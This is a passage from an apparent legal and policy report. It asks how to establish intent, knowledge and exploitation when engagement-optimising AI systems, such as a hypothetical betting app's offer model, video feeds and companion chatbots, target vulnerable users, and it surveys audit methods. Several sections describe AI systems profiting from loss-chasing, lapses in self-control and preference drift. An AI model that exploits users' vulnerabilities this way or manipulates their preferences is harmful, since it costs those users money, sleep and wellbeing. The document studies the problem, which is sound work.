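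A person can also be liable for a scheme that others carried out. According to Willamette Law Online's *FTC v. Kimoto* (2014), Kyle Kimoto argued that he was in prison when some of his company's misleading marketing began and the complaints arrived. He lost that argument because he had developed the schemes, and the FTC didn't have to prove intent. An engineer who left the betting firm before its model found the loss-chasers would be in a better position, because the engineer wrote only an objective, whereas Kimoto designed the misleading part himself.

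At the betting firm, the most important evidence would probably be an A/B test. Suppose the firm compares its new model with the old one and finds that annual deposits rise by $27.80 per customer. A manager who sees only that average learns nothing about vulnerable people. Now suppose the dashboard has a second screen, which splits customers by whether they regularly chase losses:

| Group | Customers | Extra deposits each | Total |
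|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly chase losses | 2,000 | $900 | $1.80 million |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | $10 | $0.98 million |

This screen shows that about 65% of the gain comes from 2% of customers. If access logs show that the manager opened it the day before she approved the launch, she will struggle to deny knowing where the money came from.

She might still say that she didn't know these customers were vulnerable. Perhaps only the firm's safer-gambling team knew that chasing losses is a sign of a disorder, and that team never saw the dashboard. American courts disagree about whether a company knows everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. In 2010, in a case about false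 claims for government money, another appeals court refused to combine employees' knowledge this way because it didn't want to infer a guilty state of mind from pieces of innocent knowledge.

It also matters when knowledge is assessed. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known from when he wrote the software until the trades took place, and found that he hadn't known of any mistake. Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that identifying the right moment took up much of the case. The software was deterministic, so its author had fixed its behaviour in advance. But when the betting firm's engineers wrote their model's objective, they had no idea what the model would do.

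However, each time a firm retrains its model on the same objective, it chooses that objective again. If a customer's sister writes in March that the 1 a.m. offers are ruining him, and an analyst confirms the pattern, the people who decide to retrain the model in April have had notice. The Meta employee who worried about "driving sessions" gave this kind of warning. One complaint proves little about a model with 100,000 customers, but keeping the objective after confirming a pattern could be enough to show recklessness and perhaps knowledge.

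### The advantage of not looking

The firm would discover the harm through the second dashboard screen, but that screen is also the best evidence against the firm, so a cautious lawyer might advise against building it.

The doctrine of wilful blindness removes part of this advantage by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The betting firm would meet both conditions if a manager heard the analyst's suspicions and then had the second screen removed.

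A firm that never suspected anything doesn't meet these requirements. Even if its staff had read about chatbots that learned to target vulnerable users, they could know that such models exist without believing that their own was probably one of them.

Congress went further in the Consumer Product Safety Act. Its definition of "knowingly", as reproduced by Justia, covers what a reasonable person would know, including what they would have learned by taking due care. Under a definition like that, the betting firm couldn't defend itself by saying it had no screen if a careful company would have built one.

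Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, reach a similar result mathematically. They measure how much an action deserves blame for an outcome by comparing it with an alternative:

blame = δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much the action raises the probability of the outcome, c is the extra cost of the alternative, and N, which is larger than any such cost, sets how much cost counts as an excuse. Suppose launching the model unchecked gives a 60% chance of serious harm, and a $20,000 check beforehand would cut this to 10%. With N at $1 million, blame is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

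The firm would object that it thought the chance of harm was tiny. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities it should have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading a warning about patients with heart conditions. The doctor's honest belief that the drug was safe is no excuse. The choice of N is subjective, so a court couldn't rely on the number the formula produces. But the formula does separate what the firm believed from what it would have believed after a simple check, a distinction that a defendant may want to blur.

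### Can the software have intent?

If nobody at the firm had the required state of mind, a claimant might argue that the model had it. Several researchers have defined intent in ways that don't depend on consciousness.

For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this, defining an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good as the one the agent chose. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, since he would have no reason to start the fire if he were getting paid anyway, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the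 fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Ward and colleagues changed the 2018 definition of intent partly because it could count outcomes as intended even when the agent had no power over them. Suppose a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, which gives the app's recommender a high score for watch time. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender could count as intending the viewer to fall asleep, even though it can't make anybody fall asleep.

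Ashton starts from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe or infer the result, can foresee causing it, and aims at it. Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers, even if the bomb is unreliable, because their deaths are almost certain if it works.

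*Discovering Agents* addresses the prior question of what counts as an agent. Its test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A trained model usually fails because its policy is frozen, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy if actions had different effects. For the betting app, the best candidate for having intent is therefore the whole cycle of training and retraining, which the firm's staff run.

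### The betting app, step by step

Ward and colleagues' definition works on the app as follows. The model's score is the money a customer deposits in the next hour. At 1 a.m. it can send a customer who is chasing losses an offer, which adds $9 to the score, or send nothing.

1. *The deposit.* Guarantee that the customer will deposit the extra $9 anyway. Sending nothing now scores as well as sending the offer, so the system intends the deposit.
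2. *The urge.* Suppose the offer works by sharpening the customer's urge to win the money back. Guarantee that the urge will be just as strong without an offer. The deposit then follows anyway, so the system intends to sharpen the urge, as a means to the deposit.
3. *The losing streak.* It began before the offer and the model can't change it, so the system doesn't intend it.
4. *The harm.* Guarantee that the customer's debts will get worse whatever the model does. The offer still brings in $9, so the model has as much reason as before to send it. The harm is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car.

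The second step is the valuable one because it bears on whether the policy works through a vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how much the vulnerability matters. Suppose $7 of the $9 comes from the urge and $2 from customers who like a bonus. The definition counts both as intended, because the offer stops being worth making only when both are guaranteed without it. Both would still count as intended if the urge were worth one cent.

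The fourth step depends on the objective. A customer who loses money tonight might return tomorrow and deposit more to try to win it back. If the firm scored its model on deposits over a month, the customer's losses would then be a means to a higher score, and the system would intend them.

Oblique intent does not cover the harm here, because it requires a system to foresee a side effect as almost certain, and the betting model predicts only deposits. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes definitions that can be applied without knowing what score a system is maximising, but they still require that foresight. Because the firm leaves harm out of the data, the model has no more information about it than the firm does.

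### What access the test needs

The four steps assume that the investigator already knows what causes what. To apply the definition directly, the investigator would need to know the system's objective and its internal model of cause and effect. Carroll and colleagues point out that this model is often implicit and hard to access.

Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They tried it on GPT-4, a leading chatbot model at the time. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

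A chatbot can respond to a new sentence in its prompt, but the betting model is frozen, so it can't learn that deposits are now guaranteed. An investigator would have to retrain it, crediting it with the $9 whether or not it sends an offer, and see whether the late-night offers stop. Retraining it requires the firm's training code and customer data. Testing the role of the urge is harder, because nobody can hold an urge constant in real people. The investigator would need simulated customers.

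The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. More probably, naming the explosive in English triggered its safety training. Asking a chatbot for its reasons can't replace the test, because its written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply.

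*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a measure called the intention quotient, which places a system's behaviour on a scale between the policies least and most likely to bring about an outcome. If the chance that a losing customer deposits again is 20% under the first, 50% under the second and 47% under the deployed policy, the quotient is (47 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.9. A court may find this score more useful than a yes-or-no answer. But calculating the two extremes requires a reliable model of how customers behave, which is much of what the parties would dispute.

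### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would make most of this unnecessary. They treat AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but don't have intentions as humans do. Where a law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. If a court had to ascribe an intention to the program, the court would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

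If the betting firm employed someone to phone customers at 1 a.m., and he knew they were chasing losses, a court would often treat his knowledge as the firm's. If the firm replaces him with a model, the same customers get the same offers, but no person knows that they are chasing losses. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by substituting a program for a person.

They also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty mind. The requirement protects people's liberty and keeps them from avoiding lawful speech or action for fear of a mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened. That argument is persuasive about the program, but the penalty falls on people, who can be frightened. A small company might drop harmless personalisation because it can't predict what a court will consider reasonable. That loss seems acceptable when the remedy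 is a refund, but much harder to accept when the remedy is prison.

Judges can't delete the word "knowledge" from a statute, so the proposal would need legislation for many of the rules in the first table. Ayres and Balkin mention a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have dropped the state-of-mind requirement for some securities violations unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It didn't become law.

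In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that this approach concedes too much by denying that programs have intentions. They say legal intent has never been a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who said he had signed away his farm as a joke still had to sell it, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts could likewise treat a model's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the company behind the model. In practice, this differs little from Ayres and Balkin's approach, since people or companies pay under both.

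### The firm that blames its model

One risk of talking about machine intent is that a company will present its software as the wrongdoer. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its website's chatbot had misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares, by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay the customer.

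Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn of a subtler form of the defence, in which a system's independence obscures what its makers intended or could foresee. They would treat the system's persistence in pursuing a goal as evidence of its makers' intent, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of the care they took. The model itself would never be a defendant. Shruti Rajagopalan gives a historical reason to focus on people, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

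Within these limits, a finding of machine intent could be useful evidence. If retraining showed that the betting model sends its offers to strengthen the urge to win money back, the firm could hardly call the effect on loss-chasers an accident. That would help a regulator answer the claim, under the EU AI Act, that any manipulation was "merely incidental". The finding would also put the firm on notice from the day it received the report, so keeping the objective afterwards would look reckless at best.

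The finding wouldn't show that any manager had known earlier, and an executive's personal liability or an award of punitive damages would usually depend on that knowledge. It also wouldn't prove that customers lost money they would otherwise have kept. A finding that the model did not intend the harm should help the firm very little, because under Ward and colleagues' definition, harm is a side effect whenever it doesn't itself help to raise the score, however many customers it ruins.

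## How can exploitation be told apart from giving people what they want?

Records of what people click, watch or deposit aren't enough to tell whether a system exploits them, because people may click on something they want or click in a lapse of self-control. A regulator needs separate evidence of what people want, such as the limits they set for themselves in advance or their opinion of what the system showed them. Researchers have collected such evidence about social media and, more recently, chatbots. It suggests that a good part of heavy use comes from lapses in self-control, but whether that is evidence against a particular system depends on what one compares the system with.

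### The defendant's best argument

Suppose a regulator has proved that the betting app's model sends its 1 a.m. offers to raise deposits. The firm can reply that every shop tries to raise sales, and that its customers deposit because they enjoy betting. It can add that nobody forced them to accept a bonus, and that some have accepted one a hundred times. Economists call such choices revealed preferences and usually give them more weight than survey answers, because people give up money or time when they choose but can tell a researcher whatever sounds respectable. A good product would also cause heavy use. Nobody accuses a novelist of exploitation when people stay up until 3 a.m. reading and wish the next morning that they hadn't.

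The overall figures also help defendants. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that about 42% of nearly 2,000 American adults did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, and that most thought their phones made their lives better. They estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

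### When longer visits make people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who refills it could make the guest worse off.

Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and starts the next item whenever the last one grips it. "System 2" considers whether another item is worth the time. Suppose Maya opens a video app. Each video she wants is worth v to her, and each video she watches, wanted or not, costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each video she wants, there is a chance q that she wants another. The chance that a video grips system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". The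 expected length of her visit, T, and its expected net value to her, S, are then:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. With v = 3 and W = 1, three possible feeds compare like this:

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Net value |
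|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| More interesting | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Both new feeds lengthen the average visit from three videos to five, so an A/B test would show the same gain in visit length for each. But one more than doubles the value of the visit, while the other cuts it by two-thirds. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged, so no amount of data on visit length could distinguish these two feeds.

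This can happen without any bad motive on the company's part. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make users happy and takes long visits as a sign that it has. If an optimizer kept raising p, Maya's visits would grow to six videos, at which point the app would be worth nothing to her, and just beyond that she would quit. But a regulator couldn't just ban moreishness, because livelier videos can be both harder to leave and more enjoyable, so up to a point the user may gain.

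In the model, Maya correctly predicts how her visits will go, so she never opens an app that leaves her worse off on average. This assumption favours defendants, because someone who keeps underestimating how much they will lose could return every night to an app that harms them. Repeat visits are therefore weaker evidence of benefit than they are in the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they stayed. For Maya, the difference would be one unwanted video on the current feed and three on the moreish one. This difference measures unwanted use but not welfare, since someone who never opens the app also has no unwanted use.

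### Paying people to use their phones less

The experiment behind the economists' estimates ran in 2020. In the original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), they describe recruiting about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments:

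- *Paid reductions.* For three weeks, participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use. It fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, and in the three weeks after that 12 minutes lower. This persistence suggests that use is partly habit.
- *Self-set limits.* Participants could set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day, which most of them couldn't immediately override. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

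The limits people set on their own use are the better evidence of lapses, because someone who is glad of every minute has no reason to set one. Limits also avoid the usual objection to surveys, that answers have no consequences for the person giving them. Setting a limit reveals a preference too, so a defendant who relies on revealed preferences has to explain it.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day if they had no self-control problems. The estimate is larger than the 22-minute effect of the limits because each lapse also strengthens the habit. It assumes, among other things, that demand is linear, that habits fade at a steady rate and that one person's use doesn't affect anybody else's. The researchers also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely. They call this conservative,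 because the true figure would be higher if the limits removed only some of the problem. The participants were volunteers during a pandemic. The surveys also guided them through setting limits, so a tool that people had to find in a menu would probably reduce use less.

A larger problem in court would be that the experiment measured lapses in self-control but not their cause. Every participant had the platforms' ordinary feeds, so the results don't show whether people would also overuse a feed that listed posts by date. The average is also weak evidence about a particular claimant, because self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

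Interrupting people might help identify who is lapsing. In *Can't Stop* (2026), a seven-day field study of 104 people who watched short videos, a plain pop-up reduced scrolling more than visual or vibrating signals that gradually intensified. People with low self-control benefited most from the pop-up. If a reminder to stop makes one group leave and hardly affects another, the people who left were probably not staying by choice. The study was small, though, and leaves the differences between people for further research.

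### What Twitter users said they wanted

To measure what a ranking contributes, researchers have to compare it with another one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, made with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order and rated each post on whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

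Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The ranked posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time with the ranked feed, so for political posts the ranking served its objective but went against users' preferences. But the differences in preference are small, and a company could fairly quote the overall result in its defence.

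The optimizer influences even the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Stated preferences have faults too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by participants' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as before.

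A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how a ranking can come to work against its users' values. Among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), posts from the accounts people followed tended to express values they shared (an average correlation of 0.30), but the ranking tended to amplify values that ran against theirs (−0.15). This may be because people often reply to posts they object to, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, although replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded. A user who argues with a post may therefore get more like it, even though arguing was neither a request for more nor a lapse. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and in a repeat of the study the mismatch appeared for Democrats but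 not for Republicans.

The way researchers ask people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes to the baseline feed by 48% to 29%. When a structured manual method replaced the interview, the result was 33% to 28%, too close to show a real preference. A company could therefore ask its users in a crude way, find no difference and report in good faith that they are content. Stated preferences can also differ greatly from behaviour. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), the feeds that young adults built for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random orderings did.

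### Chatbots that people like less and want more

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in gambling and drug addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions encouraged a relationship with the user and others avoided one.

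After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people more interested in future AI companionship but had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

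Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. This pattern is a more specific warning sign than heavy use, and a company could look for it with a weekly survey. It doesn't prove exploitation, however, and participants' sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The researchers also made the chatbot warm on purpose. Their results show that ratings from single conversations, which companies commonly use in training, overstate how much people will like such a chatbot later.

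Defendants can point to *Tailored to you* (2026), a multi-session study in which users of personalised chatbots did not report significantly more regret than a control group. But the study could miss a large rise in regret among a few users. If regret rose by one standard deviation among 2% of users and not at all among the rest, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the study couldn't distinguish even differences of 0.08 and 0.13 from chance.

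### Better or worse than what?

Suppose Maya's app adopts the moreish feed, with five videos a visit and a net value of 1. Whether that harms her depends on the alternative:

| Alternative | Videos | Net value | With the moreish feed, Maya is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 0 | 0 | Better off by 1 |
| A chronological feed | 2.5 | 0.5 | Better off by 0.5 |
| A feed built from what she says she wants | 3 | 3 | Worse off by 2 |
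| The feed she would choose on reflection | 2 | 4 | Worse off by 3 |

The chronological feed does badly here because its videos are duller, and each one Maya wants is worth only 1.5. When the app asks her about videos one at a time, she picks good ones, but some of them make it hard to stop watching. On reflection, knowing how her evenings tend to end, she would choose a feed that lets her stop after two videos.

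All four verdicts are correct. A company will prefer the comparison with no app, which asks whether the whole product is worth having. Even that comparison is ambiguous. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Leonardo Bursztyn and others in which social media seemed to benefit its users, but the total effect was negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. Some people stay on a platform only because everyone else is there, so they might be worse off if they alone left but better off if the platform closed.

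Preferences can also change while people use the system. Suppose that after a year Maya sincerely wants all five videos, so watching them is no longer a lapse. A visit is worth 10 by her present tastes but still 1 by last year's. Since people's tastes change anyway, the fair comparison is with what she would want by now if she had never used the feed. If she would want four videos, the visit is worth 7 by those tastes, and the feed created little of the demand it satisfies. If she would want two, the feed created all of the new demand.

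Experiments suggest that this kind of drift happens with chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people choose whether to talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them to one or the other at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it afterwards, even if they had asked for a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. When chatbot users report being satisfied, their answers therefore partly reflect how the chatbot has changed their preferences.

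Some changes are welcome, though. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticizes two definitions of natural drift, how a user's preferences would change without the system and how they would change with random recommendations, because both ignore whether users like the change. Someone who is glad that a recommender led them to love opera hasn't been exploited. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise separate permissible changes from manipulation. But a system that changes what people want may also change how they feel about having changed, so the safest evidence is what they said, before using it, that they would welcome.

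### Which comparison does the law ask for?

Under American unfairness law, an injury counts only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. People who pay for a lock on their own phone evidently find willpower insufficient, which supports a regulator's case. The firm can answer that phones already have built-in time limits for anyone who wants them. Allcott and colleagues point out that most of these limits let users override them immediately and that few people use them, partly because they are hidden in settings menus.

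A regulator will want to establish the injury by comparing the product with a slightly different version, as the judge did in the Amazon case when he considered an app store that asked before charging. For Maya's app, that suggests a comparison with a feed from the lower half of the table, provided the company could build one.

To prove material distortion under European law, a regulator has to link a change in behaviour to an impaired decision. An A/B test can show that the 1 a.m. offers changed what customers did, but a bargain would also change what they did. A gap between people's plans and their behaviour suggests that their decisions were impaired, but doesn't show that the offers were the cause. A regulator who has both kinds of evidence has a much stronger case.

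Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more. The betting firm could ask customers on a quiet afternoon whether to block late-night offers on evenings when they are losing. Suppose 60% of regular loss-chasers and 5% of other customers say yes. If the firm's earlier A/B tests show that each offer added $9 to the deposits of the people who said yes, the model was earning money from decisions that those customers reject when they are calm.

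That would be good evidence of distortion, but it would miss customers who don't foresee the problem. In the 2020 experiment, the control group underestimated its future use by about 4%, even after a reminder of its recent use. People chasing losses may misjudge their future use by much more.

### Choosing people's preferences for them

Critics can object that all these measures require somebody to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes counts. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show from data, that system 2's wishes are the real ones. If a man bets at 1 a.m. and regrets it at breakfast, a regulator that sides with his regret may be imposing its own preference for moderation. He may not have one settled preference. In the design sessions reported in *SwitchTube* (2026), YouTube users wanted different amounts of control in different situations. *Can't Stop* adds that people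 may not find the interventions that cut screen time acceptable. A uniform limit would also restrict the 42% who are content with their phone use.

A regulator can avoid much of this by letting users decide and making the company respect their decisions. Allcott and colleagues suggest prompting people to set limits, or providing default limits that they can change or switch off. A delay of a few minutes before an override takes effect would still let users override their limits, while giving the urge time to fade. If users could block late-night offers with a button, a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether anyone ought to be betting at 1 a.m. Somebody still has to choose the default. At present the company does, and it has reason to choose whatever raises the objective.

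This answer is weaker for people who don't recognise that they have a problem, and for teenagers, who may not have formed long-run preferences about their use. For both groups, a regulator would have to rely on evidence of harm, such as debt, lost sleep or illness, and accept that it is overriding some people's choices.

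## What can an outside auditor show without access to the system?

An outside auditor can show that a system treats people who seem vulnerable differently from others. The three main methods are running scripted accounts that pose as vulnerable users, collecting records from real users, and inferring from the system's behaviour what it seems to optimize for. None of these alone can prove that the system harmed real people or that the different treatment raised the metric it optimizes. But an auditor can start without the company's help, and the results may give a regulator reason to demand the company's records.

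### Thirty fake accounts on TikTok

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open new accounts, have software run them by a script, and record what the platform shows each one. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, did this with 30 TikTok accounts during the first week of January 2026:

1. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The others searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 of the resulting videos.
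2. Every day, each account scrolled through 40 videos in its "For You" feed, while an AI model judged from screenshots which ones concerned mental health.
3. A third of the accounts watched those videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest. Another third did the reverse, and the last third watched everything for six to eight seconds. No account liked or followed anything.
4. Afterwards, the AI model labelled mental health videos as potentially supportive or potentially harmful. The harmful label covered suicide and self-harm, misinformation, amateur self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", which dismisses real distress.

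The accounts received 8,727 videos in all:

| What the account did with mental health videos | Share about mental health | Potentially harmful, after a distress search | Potentially harmful, after a help search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingered on them | 45% | 27% | 18% |
| Watched them like any others | 16–20% | 19% | 13% |
| Skipped them | 11–13% | 12% | 9% |

The researchers controlled what each account did, so the experiment is good evidence that lingering caused the feed to show more mental health videos. The European Commission describes a similar pattern in its preliminary findings on TikTok's rabbit holes. But in the experiment, lingering roughly quadrupled the share of mental health videos compared with skipping, and only about doubled the share of harmful ones. That looks more like the result of matching videos to someone's interest in a topic than of selecting harmful videos for people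 in distress.

TikTok's lawyers could challenge the audit on several grounds. Every account began with a mental health search, so the audit can't show how many harmful videos an ordinary new user gets. Each combination of search and behaviour had only five accounts. When a person checked 100 of the AI model's labels, more than a third of the videos it had flagged as being about mental health were not, and it was even less accurate at spotting harmful ones. Jamie and colleagues reply that such errors should matter little when comparing groups, provided they are equally common in each. That is uncertain here, because the groups saw quite different mixes of videos. The study's appendix also puts the harmful share at about 42% for the feeds of accounts that lingered, excluding search results. Search results made up less than 5% of the videos, so excluding them can't explain the gap between 42%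 and the figures in the table.

Auditors posing as children have had mixed results. Jamie and colleagues' *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) found that accounts registered as under 18 encountered harmful content about as often as adult accounts. Another audit, of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, found that accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts with older registered ages. Equal exposure could still count against a platform under the DSA's duty to keep minors safe, even though it isn't targeting.

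### When a script is a poor stand-in for a person

A script can imitate a depressed user's viewing, but the platform's recommendations can't harm it because it can't be depressed. It also behaves more consistently than a real teenager, who may linger on a bleak video and then watch football, or put the phone down when a friend calls.

Scripted accounts also often watch an unrealistic number of videos. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each account watched about 500 a day, whereas the median real user watches about 90. A feed that narrows within a day for the scripted account might take most of a week to narrow for that user. Jamie and colleagues set the number too low, at 40 a day.

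Platforms also try to detect automated accounts. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification* used software to make its accounts look human. TikTok suspended one of Jamie and colleagues' accounts partway through the week. If a platform recognises a fake account but leaves it running, it could show that account a cleaner feed than real users get.

Results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits reproduced poorly and that their findings held only for a short time. An audit from January 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what a teenager saw in 2024, and a company can respond that it has since retrained the model. An auditor can partly address this by repeating the same test every month and keeping the recordings.

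Scripted accounts would hardly work for the betting app because they would have to pass identity checks and lose real money. Twenty accounts losing $300 a night for a month would cost $180,000.

### Records that users hand over

The betting app's auditor can get the records it needs from real customers. In a data donation study, volunteers download their own history from a service, as European privacy law entitles them to do, and give researchers a copy. The researchers remove names and other identifying details, and often ask the volunteers to fill in questionnaires. Donors, unlike scripted accounts, can be vulnerable, and the questionnaires can measure that vulnerability.

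Angel Hwang and colleagues collected 553 donated conversations with Character.AI and with Replika, a companion chatbot. The donors also answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 145 of these conversations, from 47 Character.AI users and 45 Replika users, after excluding those that were very short or pure fiction. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, the Replika users at higher psychological risk averaged about 17, and the others about 5.

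People choose whether to donate their chatbot conversations and which ones to share. Someone might leave out the most embarrassing ones, or donate only because a chatbot had upset them. The donated files can also lack context. Users create many of Character.AI's characters, and the files don't include the instructions those users wrote, so an auditor can't tell whether a reply was cold because of the company's model or because the character's creator had asked for a cold character.

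Recruiting enough vulnerable people is also hard. If 2% of the betting app's customers regularly chase losses, 200 randomly chosen donors would include about four of them. An auditor could recruit through clinics instead, but would then hear mostly from people who had been harmed. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a survey of 78 young TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre, in which 43% said the app had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. That is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish how often the app shows such content to other teenagers. Public complaints have the same weakness. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use. The entries describe what users felt, but not whether a chatbot treated them differently from anybody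 else.

Donated records can also show how much of a feed is personalised. *AutoLike* cites an analysis of real TikTok users' data which found that 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised. Some of a depressed user's bleak videos might therefore be popular ones that everybody gets, so an auditor needs to compare that user's feed with those of similar users who aren't depressed.

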